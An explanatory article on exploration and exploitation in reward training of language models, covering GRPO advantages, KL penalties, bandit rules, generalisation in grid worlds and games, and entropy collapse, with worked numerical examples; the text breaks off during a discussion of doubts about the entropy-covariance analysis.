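# Exploration and exploitation in training language models, and their effect on generalisation

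## What exploring and exploiting mean when a language model is trained

A learner exploits when it chooses the action that it currently estimates to be best, and explores when it chooses an action whose value is still uncertain, in order to learn about it. Any system that learns by trial and error has to divide its attempts between the two, because it finds out how good an action is only by taking it. Statisticians began working on this problem in the 1930s as a question about the design of experiments.

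Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Most then train it further by reward. The model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A response the model never writes gets no score, so what the model learns depends on which responses it happens to try. Researchers disagree about how much trying a wider range of responses during training helps the model with problems and conversations it wasn't trained on.

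### The training loop

Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the loop for training on human feedback. The trainer draws a prompt from a dataset, and the model writes one or more responses. A scoring system gives each response a number, the reward. An optimiser then shifts the model's parameters so that high-reward responses become more probable, and the loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands or millions of batches. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. They call one complete response sampled during training a rollout.

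The source of the reward varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and then scores the language model's responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one or by running tests on code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes earlier, needs no reward because it trains the model to imitate examples of what to write. Training with rewards needs exploration because a reward only grades what the model wrote and doesn't indicate whether a better response existed.

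The update follows a formula known as the policy gradient:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y a sampled response, π(y | x) the policy's probability for that response, and θ the model's parameters. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes y more likely. The advantage A is how much better y scored than the average for its prompt. The update makes y more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Responses that were not sampled do not appear in the formula, so the update uses no evidence about their quality. Their probabilities still change, because all the probabilities must sum to one and all depend on the same parameters.

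To get the advantage, the trainer must estimate the average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, trains a separate network for this. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant that uses less compute. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest.

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

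Suppose the policy writes 8 responses to a mathematics problem and 2 are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (A course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, uses the sample standard deviation, which would turn these figures into +1.62 and −0.54.)

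*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the formula reduces to √((1−p)/p) for right answers and −√(p/(1−p)) for wrong ones, where p is the share of the group that is right. Right answers therefore get a larger advantage when they are rarer. A single right answer among eight gets +2.65, while each of seven right answers gets only +0.38. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A policy that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, so GRPO will usually have no right answer to reinforce.

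Many recipes also include a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the reward training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In effect, training then maximises the average of

reward − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where β sets the price. A response that the policy now gives 20 times as often as the reference model did costs about 3β. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the penalty as a brake on exploration, and also warns that without it the policy might collapse to a single high-reward template. The two statements are compatible. The penalty makes it expensive to move towards responses that the reference model hardly ever gave, and equally expensive to abandon the variety that the reference model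 had. Some recipes leave the penalty out: the version of GRPO that Li and colleagues analyse has no KL term.

### The trade-off with two options

Theorists call the simplest form of the trade-off a "multi-armed bandit", after a slot machine with several levers. Suppose a model can answer some type of question in two styles. Style A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and style B in 1 of 3. Three standard rules give different answers about what to do next.

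| Rule | Style A | Style B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (observed success rate) | 0.60 | 0.33 | A |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 (chance of selection) | 95% | 5% | almost always A |
| Upper confidence bound, constant 1 (score) | 1.11 | 1.26 | B |

The greedy rule only exploits. It stays with A as long as A's record looks better, which may be permanently, even though three tries are weak evidence against B. A style with a true success rate of 70% still succeeds at most once in three tries about 22% of the time.

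An epsilon-greedy rule picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the option that looks best. With ε at 0.1 and two options, A and B, B gets 5% of the tries while it looks worse than A. B will therefore keep being tried, but its share would still be 5% after a thousand failures, because the rule ignores how much evidence there is.

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule scores each option by its success rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, c · √(ln N / n), where N is the total number of tries so far, n is the number of tries of that option, and c is a constant that sets the strength of the exploration. With c = 1 and 13 total tries, A scores 0.600 + 0.506 = 1.106 and B scores 0.333 + 0.925 = 1.258, so the rule picks B. If B then fails, its score drops to 1.06, below A's 1.11, and the rule returns to A. If B succeeds, its score rises to 1.31 and the rule picks it again.

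Language models fit this picture only loosely. A bandit has few enough levers for a table to hold a record of each, but a language model can write so many different responses that nearly all of them have no record. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* adds that, outside the bandit setting, rewards may come late and value estimates depend on one another, so practitioners typically have to test what works. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If each step is right 90% of the time, a 20-step solution succeeds 12% of the time and a 40-step solution 1.5%.

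### Passive and directed exploration

In most reward training, the model explores only by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, without a method like UCB. A setting called temperature makes those probabilities flatter or sharper before the draw; GRPO commonly uses 1.0, which leaves them unchanged. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this reliance on random sampling passive exploration, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that early forms of online RLHF, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for comparison, relied mainly on it.

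Passive exploration may never try the best action if the policy gives it a very small probability, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) observes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* gives a proof for online DPO, an algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, collects preferences between them and refits the policy. For some starting policies, and with a probability that does not shrink, every policy the algorithm produces remains worse than the best policy for as many as ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is again the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but fewer than two at β = 0.1, so the theorem matters only when the penalty is small. The proof also uses a starting policy constructed to be bad, and does not show how often real models start that way.

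Directed exploration deliberately produces variety by rewarding or prompting for what is new or uncertain. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) tests ordinary RLHF with the policy refreshed never, periodically or at every batch. It compares these versions with a scheme that also trains a model of how uncertain the reward estimates are and uses it to guide the selection of responses, which is similar in principle to UCB. Novelty bonuses, which add reward for responses unlike earlier ones, are also a form of directed exploration.

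### What counts as an action

So far "action" has mostly meant a whole response, and many RLHF implementations treat it that way. In Yang and colleagues' formal account, the action is instead the next token, which the policy picks from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens in the case of Meta's Llama 3. An action can also be a solution strategy, which many different responses may share, or a turn in a dialogue. When a model writes a single response, each new token extends the text, and all the randomness lies in the policy. In a conversation the user replies, so a turn also affects which situation the model meets next. A common shortcut in training is to treat the dialogue so far as a prompt and the next turn as the response.

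Responses can vary at one of these levels without varying at another. For example, a model asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can pair the first number with the last and so on, apply the formula n(n+1)/2, or write a short program. Twenty responses that all pair the numbers, each in different words, use only one strategy.

The usual measure of variety in training is policy entropy, −Σ p log p, taken over the probabilities p of every possible next token and averaged over positions. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when the policy is almost certain. Researchers call an early, steep fall in it entropy collapse. A choice between two tokens at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, while one at 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Average entropy does not measure how many strategies the policy has. A 500-token answer in which every token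 is an even choice between two synonyms has an average entropy of 0.69 but only one strategy. If a single early token instead decides between two methods at even odds and every other token is certain, the policy has two strategies but an average entropy of only 0.0014.

Training runs show the same mismatch. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text, *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that token entropy collapsed while semantic entropy, a measure of the spread over reasoning strategies, stayed high. Conversely, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that a model can keep its token entropy high by shuffling locally plausible tokens that lead to invalid reasoning. Measuring entropy over whole responses does not solve this problem, since wrong responses vastly outnumber right ones and count just as much towards the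 total.

Counting strategies directly requires a judge or a label. *LaDi-RL* (2026) used another language model, GPT-5, to estimate what share of sampled solutions represented distinct strategies. The share was only 0.18 to 0.22 under two training methods that explore token by token, and up to 0.52 under a method that varies the reasoning path as a whole. These figures depend on how well GPT-5 can tell whether two strategies are different. *DyJR* (2026) avoided a judge in a test on database queries by constructing several families of solutions and giving each its own opening phrase, so that a program could count them. However, the families were constructed to be distinct, and a new strategy would have no label.

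### Three kinds of diversity

The literature uses "diversity" for three different things. It can mean the variety of actions the policy tries during training, the variety of training tasks (prompts, subjects and environments) the trainer supplies, or the variety of outputs the finished model produces when people use it.

These can vary independently. In a run on 10,000 different problems, the model may try only one method for each, while in a run on one narrow type of puzzle it may try dozens. Yang and colleagues class curriculum learning, which schedules problems by difficulty, as an indirect form of exploration, although it changes the tasks and not how the model chooses actions. Variety during training also doesn't guarantee a better final model. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) tracked two diversity-promoting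 methods that raised policy entropy substantially during training without a matching gain in reasoning. It measured the finished models' diversity separately, first across eight responses per problem and then across only the correct responses, because incorrect responses can also be diverse.

Another common measure of the finished model is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy, while pass@k at large k shows coverage, the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts. For example, if one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half, and a second model solves every problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt, the first has the higher pass@1, at 50% against 30%. At pass@16, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 99.7%. High coverage does not by itself imply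 many strategies, because one unreliable method also succeeds if it is repeated often enough. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to produce sets of responses that are accurate together and varied in strategy, therefore reports coverage and output diversity as separate results.

Orney and colleagues read higher coverage as a sign of better generalisation, but generalisation can mean several things. A model may face new problems of the kind it trained on, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. For a policy trained by reward on competition mathematics, an unseen competition problem is new but in-distribution, while a long conversation about a lease is OOD. Whether an input counts as OOD depends on which training data is meant. The model probably read a good deal about leases when it was learning to predict text, and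 they were missing only from its reward training.

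## Why trying more actions can help in unseen situations

Once a learner has found a good action, trying others helps little unless the learner will later face situations where that action fails. Researchers first made this argument precise for agents that play games and move through simulated rooms. In that work, agents train in a limited set of environments from a much larger family, and their score on the rest measures how well they generalise.

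### Many environments, few of them seen

The formal setting is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state. The contextual version adds a context to each state, which stays the same for a whole episode and can affect the layout, the rewards, the effects of actions or the starting point. In a maze game with thousands of generated levels, the level is the context. The agent trains on some contexts and then faces new ones with no further training. The aim is to find a single policy with the highest average return (total reward per episode) across all contexts.

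Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that a single policy is optimal in every environment of the family. They argue that exploration can help in two ways. It can speed up learning in the training environments, and an agent that does better there usually does better in new ones too. It can also teach the agent about places that are off the best route in training but may be on the best route in another environment. They isolate the second effect in a very small world.

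### The five-by-five grid

The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 grid. In training it always starts at (0,0), and the goal is at (4,0), four steps along the same edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while every other step reduces the return by 0.04, so the best possible return is 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. In the test the agent starts at (0,4), the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The shortest route takes eight steps, for a return of 2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72. An agent that never finds the goal reaches the 250-step limit with a return of −10.

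Both learners in the main comparison use Q-learning. This method keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each of the 100 combinations of cell and direction. The entry estimates the return from taking that step and acting well afterwards. After each step the learner adjusts the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next cell, α is the learning rate, and γ, set at 0.9, is the discount on later rewards. Each update passes information back by one cell, so an entry far from the goal becomes accurate only after many visits to it and to the cells in between.

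The learners differ only in how they pick their steps. One is epsilon-greedy, and the other uses the UCB bonus for rarely tried actions, counting each direction from each cell separately. Jiang and colleagues tried ten exploration strengths for each learner, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes at every strength, and compared the learners at their best settings.

Both learners quickly reached the best return from the training start. From the test start, UCB found the best route with almost no variation between runs, while epsilon-greedy did much worse on average and varied widely. Epsilon-greedy leaves the route it rates best only by chance, and every training episode starts in the same corner. The cells around (0,4), which it doesn't need for a good training score, therefore get few updates, and their entries stay inaccurate. Under UCB, the bonus for a rarely tried direction grows until the agent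 takes it, so the whole table gets filled in. Adding more randomness to epsilon-greedy didn't close the gap. It did best with ε at 0.9, which is close to a random walk, and still fell far short of UCB.

Theory also supports trying more actions. Q-learning takes some number of steps before all its values are accurate, and a known bound on that number is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits its least-visited combination of state and action. If the agent tries that combination a tenth as often, the bound is ten times as large.

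A policy-gradient learner, from the same family of methods as PPO and GRPO, scored between the other two. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it beat epsilon-greedy because it learns from whole trajectories at once, so reaching the goal immediately affects what it learns about distant cells. If so, some of epsilon-greedy's weakness comes from one-step updates, which GRPO doesn't use, and the contrast between 1.88 mastered and 1.72 missed may overstate the problem for language models.

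### From a table to video games

Larger games have too many states to count visits, so the agent needs another way to estimate its uncertainty. That uncertainty can be epistemic, which shrinks with more data, or aleatoric, which doesn't. Contextual problems have a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, because the same screen can have different values in different levels and the agent can't tell which level it is in. An exploration bonus that rewards both kinds would keep sending the agent back to places where there is nothing left to learn.

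Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), separates the two. Several output heads share one network, and each predicts the spread of possible returns as a list of quantiles. Disagreement between heads about the same quantile counts as reducible uncertainty, and the spread between the averaged quantiles counts as irreducible. Suppose two heads each predict two quantiles. If both predict 0 and 10, they agree that the outcome is a gamble, so the reducible variance is 0 and the irreducible variance is 25. If one predicts 2 and 2 while the other predicts 8 and 8, the reducible variance is 9 and the irreducible variance is 0. The average prediction is 5 in both cases, but only the second earns a bonus. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

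Q(s, a) + φ · σ_epistemic(s, a)

where φ sets the strength of exploration. Parallel copies of the agent use different values of φ, so that some of them keep exploring after the policy has become good.

On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. The results varied greatly by game. The table compares EDE with PPO and IDAAC, a strong method built on PPO.

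| Game (score on test levels) | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| Chaser | 3.5 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to EDE, because Jiang and colleagues tuned it only on Bigfish, while IDAAC used settings specific to each game. But not all of EDE's gains reflect better transfer. On Bigfish's training levels, EDE scored 27.5 and PPO scored 9.2. Both lost about 5.5 points on the test levels, so EDE's whole advantage was already present in training. This fits the claim that exploration speeds up learning, but it gives little evidence about whether knowledge gathered off the best route helps on unseen levels.

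The same holds for Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Replacing only the exploration rule in an agent called Rainbow raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. Crafter has no separate test worlds, so the result shows that the agent learned more efficiently across many environments but doesn't show that it would succeed in withheld ones.

### States that training can never reach

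In the grid, the agent could walk to the test start during training, so it only had to have been there before and didn't need to infer anything about an unfamiliar place. Most new situations can't be reached by any sequence of actions in training, and *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) examines why exploration should help in those too.

One example is a cross-shaped world with the goal at its centre. Four training tasks start the agent on different arms, each with its own background colour. Along the best routes, each colour always goes with the same correct action, such as "down" or "left". An agent trained with PPO solved all four tasks but did not reliably solve the task when the colour was new, probably because it had learned to use colour as a cue. If the agent instead learns from every position it can reach, each colour appears with all four actions and is no longer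 a useful cue. Exploration here works like data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples so that a model learns to ignore irrelevant features.

The Explore-Go method creates this variety by starting each episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps, in which the agent ignores the task reward. Ordinary training then begins wherever those steps end, and the main agent does not learn from them. In the cross world, this greatly improved performance on new colours. On Procgen, the method made no clear difference in 11 of 16 games, seemed to help in three and seemed to hurt slightly in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent failed to find interesting starting points.

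Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain why the exploratory steps are a poor source of training data. They trained agents on 200 layouts of a four-room maze and tested them on 200 that the agents could not have reached. An agent that explored throughout training, using one component of EDE, covered more of the maze than the Explore-Go agent, but it generalised worse and its value estimates were less accurate. Q-learning computes each value from the values of neighbouring states, so when exploration passes through states that the agent rarely visits, errors spread from one estimate to the next. Explore-Go lets the agent act normally from its new starting points, which gives it better estimates there. Wider coverage therefore helps most when the agent also learns accurate values for the states it visits.

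### When the best training policy is a poor bet

Even an agent that has explored its training environments completely can still be uncertain about new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough practice, the robot reads every training map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos. More exploration of the training zoos wouldn't reveal this, because the map is the best guide in all of them. Perfect map-reading would be optimal in every zoo, but the robot can't learn it from a few maps.

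Ghosh and colleagues call their formal version of this problem the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent can't see the full state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. Given training data D, many environments M remain possible, each with some probability P(M | D). Each test episode is then like a draw from those possibilities:

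expected test return of π = average over M ~ P(M | D) of the return of π in M

The equation holds if the agent's prior beliefs about environments are correct. The policy that maximises the right-hand side may differ from the best policy for any single environment, and may even take actions that are suboptimal in all of them.

A second example turns image classification into a game of repeated guesses. The agent sees one image, loses a point for each wrong label and continues until it is right. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three labels. If it tries them in that order, it makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. Standard training produces a policy that always gives the same label for the same image, which is optimal on training images because their labels are known. With a limit of 20 guesses, repeating the most likely label leads to 0.4 × 20 = 8 wrong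 guesses on average. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses should choose at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, and would make about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

Random choice helps here, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness, such as a bonus for high policy entropy, can still fail badly. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. An agent should act decisively in a familiar maze and try different routes in an unfamiliar one. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from the combined policy. It beat PPO on test levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth.

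The grid example concerned what a policy tries during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, connect this to what a language model does after training. They show that a policy can be optimal under the usual objective by memorising the training answers, so it has no incentive to try an approach, notice that it has failed and switch. In one experiment, a small transformer must write one digit three times in a row. The rewarded digit is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. With ordinary training, the model memorised 000 and 111 and generalised poorly. When training gave it credit for trying sequences it had not yet ruled out, it did well in the test, and better still when the candidates were only 000, 111 and 222. That list included the test answer, an advantage a model may not have on a truly new problem. On mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 0.4 to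 1.9 percentage points on average.

### The premises, applied to language models

Trying more actions in training can help in unseen situations only if they share structure with the training situations. Language tasks often share such structure. For example, checking a result by substitution works in many kinds of problem, and asking what a vague request means is useful in many conversations. Jiang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that one policy is best everywhere, which is less likely to hold because two people can send the same prompt and want different answers. A policy that learns something general, such as when to ask, can still serve them better than one that guesses, but it won't learn this from varied training unless the reward reflects what each person wanted.

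**The policy must retain what it learned off the best path.** The grid learner has a separate entry for every cell, so it can keep accurate values for cells it no longer visits. A language model uses the same parameters for everything, so later updates can overwrite what it learned earlier. GRPO also keeps no estimate of how good the rejected alternatives were. It usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a solution takes a wrong turn, recovers well and then fails on the last line, training discourages the recovery along with the mistakes. The model therefore learns recovery mainly from responses that go wrong but still reach the right answer. However, GRPO doesn't build its estimates from neighbouring states, so it avoids the spread of errors that Weltevrede and colleagues found. Where a program can check the final answer, even an unusual response gets an accurate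 score.

Exploration helps only if it supplies knowledge that the learner lacks. It does so in the grid, where the table starts out empty. A language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so after reward training on mathematics, its performance on questions about leases may depend more on whether training preserved that knowledge than on how widely the model explored.

Pretraining also limits what exploration can find at a reasonable cost. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the limit with a coverage coefficient:

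C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here π* is the best policy once the KL penalty is included, and π_ref is the model before reward training. If the best policy would write a certain proof half the time and the starting model writes it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of C or exp(R/β) samples, whichever is smaller, where R is the maximum reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Better exploration can greatly reduce how many responses need a grade, but it cannot lower this bound on how many the model must generate. The theorem covers a simplified class of models in which training changes only a final linear layer. It agrees with the practical observation in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) that reward training for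 language agents mostly refines behaviour the starting model already supports.

### Single answers, agents and conversations

The analogy is weakest when a model writes one answer to one prompt. Since each token only extends the text, the model has no environment to discover. Foster and colleagues note that this makes the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, a bandit in which the best lever depends on the prompt. Trying several methods can still show which ones work on which problems. But the model has no equivalent of the unvisited corner of the grid, except for partial solutions that it might later have to continue. It also can't eliminate wrong answers as the image classifier does, because it gets no feedback before it commits to an answer. It can only check its own reasoning as it writes.

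A language model that acts in an environment over many steps is much closer to the original setting. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent trained with GRPO in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation. When told to turn on a red light bulb that isn't in the room, the agent tries to act on the bulb instead of looking for it. The agent can't know from pretraining where this bulb is. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that such behaviour is common in agents trained only on task success. They propose letting an agent explore before it receives a task and then giving it a summary of what it found, as the zoo robot might look through the windows first.

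Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, tested exploration during training more directly. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulator. The settings were identical, except that one copy lost a little reward whenever an observation repeated an earlier one. In unfamiliar scenes, the penalised agent found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for the other agent. The gap was smaller in familiar scenes (87.5% compared with 76.6%). We would expect this pattern if exploration taught a habit of searching as well as facts about the training rooms, but the comparison used only one trained model of each kind and 128 episodes per condition.

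Repetition is easy to detect in the simulator because it describes the same state in the same words every time. People vary their wording, so a conversation would need a looser test of whether a reply contained anything new. Otherwise, dialogue fits the epistemic POMDP well. The user's knowledge and aims are the hidden context, and a clarifying question uses a turn but can reveal part of it. Whether training teaches the model to ask such questions depends on how many future turns the reward accounts for. Training often scores only the next turn as a shortcut, in which case the question gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible later, unless the grader anticipates that benefit.

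## Why reward training narrows what the model tries

Under passive exploration, a model can learn only from responses it is reasonably likely to sample. Ordinary reward training shrinks that set, mostly in the first tenth of a run.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked policy entropy while training 11 base models on mathematics and code problems that a program could check. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt and dropped every prompt whose responses were all right or all wrong. By default they used no KL penalty. In every run, entropy fell steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first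 200 of 2,400 update steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

### The entropy-performance law

When Cui and colleagues plotted each model's validation accuracy against its entropy, a simple curve fitted the points closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

In the formula R = −a · exp(H) + b, R is the accuracy, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and type of task. The slope of the curve is −a · exp(H), so a sets how much accuracy the model gains for a small loss of entropy, while b sets the height of the curve. Since entropy can't fall below zero, the highest accuracy the formula allows is b − a.

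Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. A model that starts with an entropy of 0.6 has an accuracy of 34%. When its entropy has fallen to 0.1, its accuracy is 48%. The model has gained 14 points by losing five sixths of its entropy, and losing the rest can add only two more, for a maximum of 50%.

Cui and colleagues also used the curve from the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about 1%. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for the same model, which suggests that a and b depend on the model and the data rather than on the algorithm.

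A good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy. In an ordinary run, entropy falls and accuracy rises, both quickly at first before levelling off, and a curve with two free constants can often link two quantities that change this way. Cui and colleagues note that other groups, using different models or off-policy data, saw different patterns. Their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, kept entropy higher and still ended with better accuracy than plain GRPO.

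Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a more general law from a model in which training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. In this model, the gap between accuracy and its maximum is proportional to exp(H/κ), where κ depends on how many strategies are almost as good as the best one. Cui and colleagues' formula is the case κ = 1. The derivation assumes that all strategies start equally likely, which is far from true of a pretrained language model.

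### What one update does to entropy

A language model computes a number z, called a logit, for every possible action, and converts the logits into probabilities with π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z). Suppose that an update adds a small amount δ_a to each logit. Adding the same amount to all of them would change nothing, so only differences from the average matter. Each probability changes by about

π(a) · (δ_a − δ̄)

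where δ̄ is the average of the δ values, weighted by the probabilities. Putting this into the entropy formula −Σ π log π gives

change in H ≈ −Σ π(a) · (δ_a − δ̄) · log π(a) = −Cov( log π(a), δ_a )

The covariance is positive when the actions that were already likely also get the larger increases, and entropy then falls. Under the policy gradient, δ_a equals η · π(a) · A(a), where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. Therefore

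change in H ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a) · A(a) )

A policy that gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.802. In this example, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, and η is 1.

If the common answer is right, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. Multiplying each advantage by its answer's probability gives logit changes of +0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. If the rare answer is right, the average reward is 0.1, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9, and the logit changes are −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09.

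| | Common answer | Middle answer | Rare answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.802 |
| After, if the common answer is right | 0.764 | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0.700 |
| After, if the rare answer is right | 0.681 | 0.205 | 0.114 | 0.834 |

The covariance formula predicts changes of −0.099 in the first case and +0.032 in the second, close to the actual changes of −0.102 and +0.032. The fall is about three times as large as the rise because the policy gradient scales each step by how often the policy samples the answer.

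*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a test for what counts as rare. Raising a single logit lowers entropy if that action's probability is above exp(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. In the example, the threshold is 0.45, so the middle answer counts as rare too. The increase in entropy is temporary because, if training keeps rewarding the rare answer, that answer eventually becomes the common one and entropy falls towards zero. Liu proves a similar result for strategies, where entropy rises before it collapses only if the better strategies start with too little probability.

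Real training mostly resembles the first case, because a pretrained model's likely responses are correct more often than its unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. The covariance stayed positive throughout, followed a curve similar to that of entropy loss, and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

### When several answers are right

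When a question has one right answer, the policy should learn to give it every time. Narrowing does more harm when several answers or methods are right. Suppose the common and rare answers in the example are both right. Each has an advantage of +0.2, but the update raises the common answer's logit by 0.14 and the rare answer's by only 0.02. The common answer is now 7.9 times as likely as the rare one, up from 7 times. Further updates keep widening the gap, although both answers earn full reward.

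Chance adds to this, because a group of eight samples contains no copy of the rare answer 43% of the time, and training then reinforces only the common one. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reward training from November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which a narrower policy finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set. It treats managing this loop as the central problem of keeping a run stable.

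The loop also magnifies differences from before reward training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared a model trained to imitate example solutions for 1 epoch (one pass through the data) with one trained for 5.8 epochs. The first model's entropy at the worst token was 4.3 times the second's at step 10 of GRPO and 12.3 times the second's by step 400.

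d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested the case of several right answers directly. They built problems with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checker that reports both whether an answer is right and which solution it is. This avoids the need for a judge and ignores differences in wording. Their measure is the chance that two right answers to the same problem are different solutions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three algorithms in five kinds of task, and the measure fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

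The researchers also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models were nearly always right but produced fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, on problems with up to 355 solutions. The test can't show how much of this concentration on a few solutions came from reward training, because the researchers had no access to earlier versions of the models.

### Doubts about covariance and the law

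Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, using GRPO and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Across five training set-ups, they found that the covariance correlated only weakly with the actual change in entropy.

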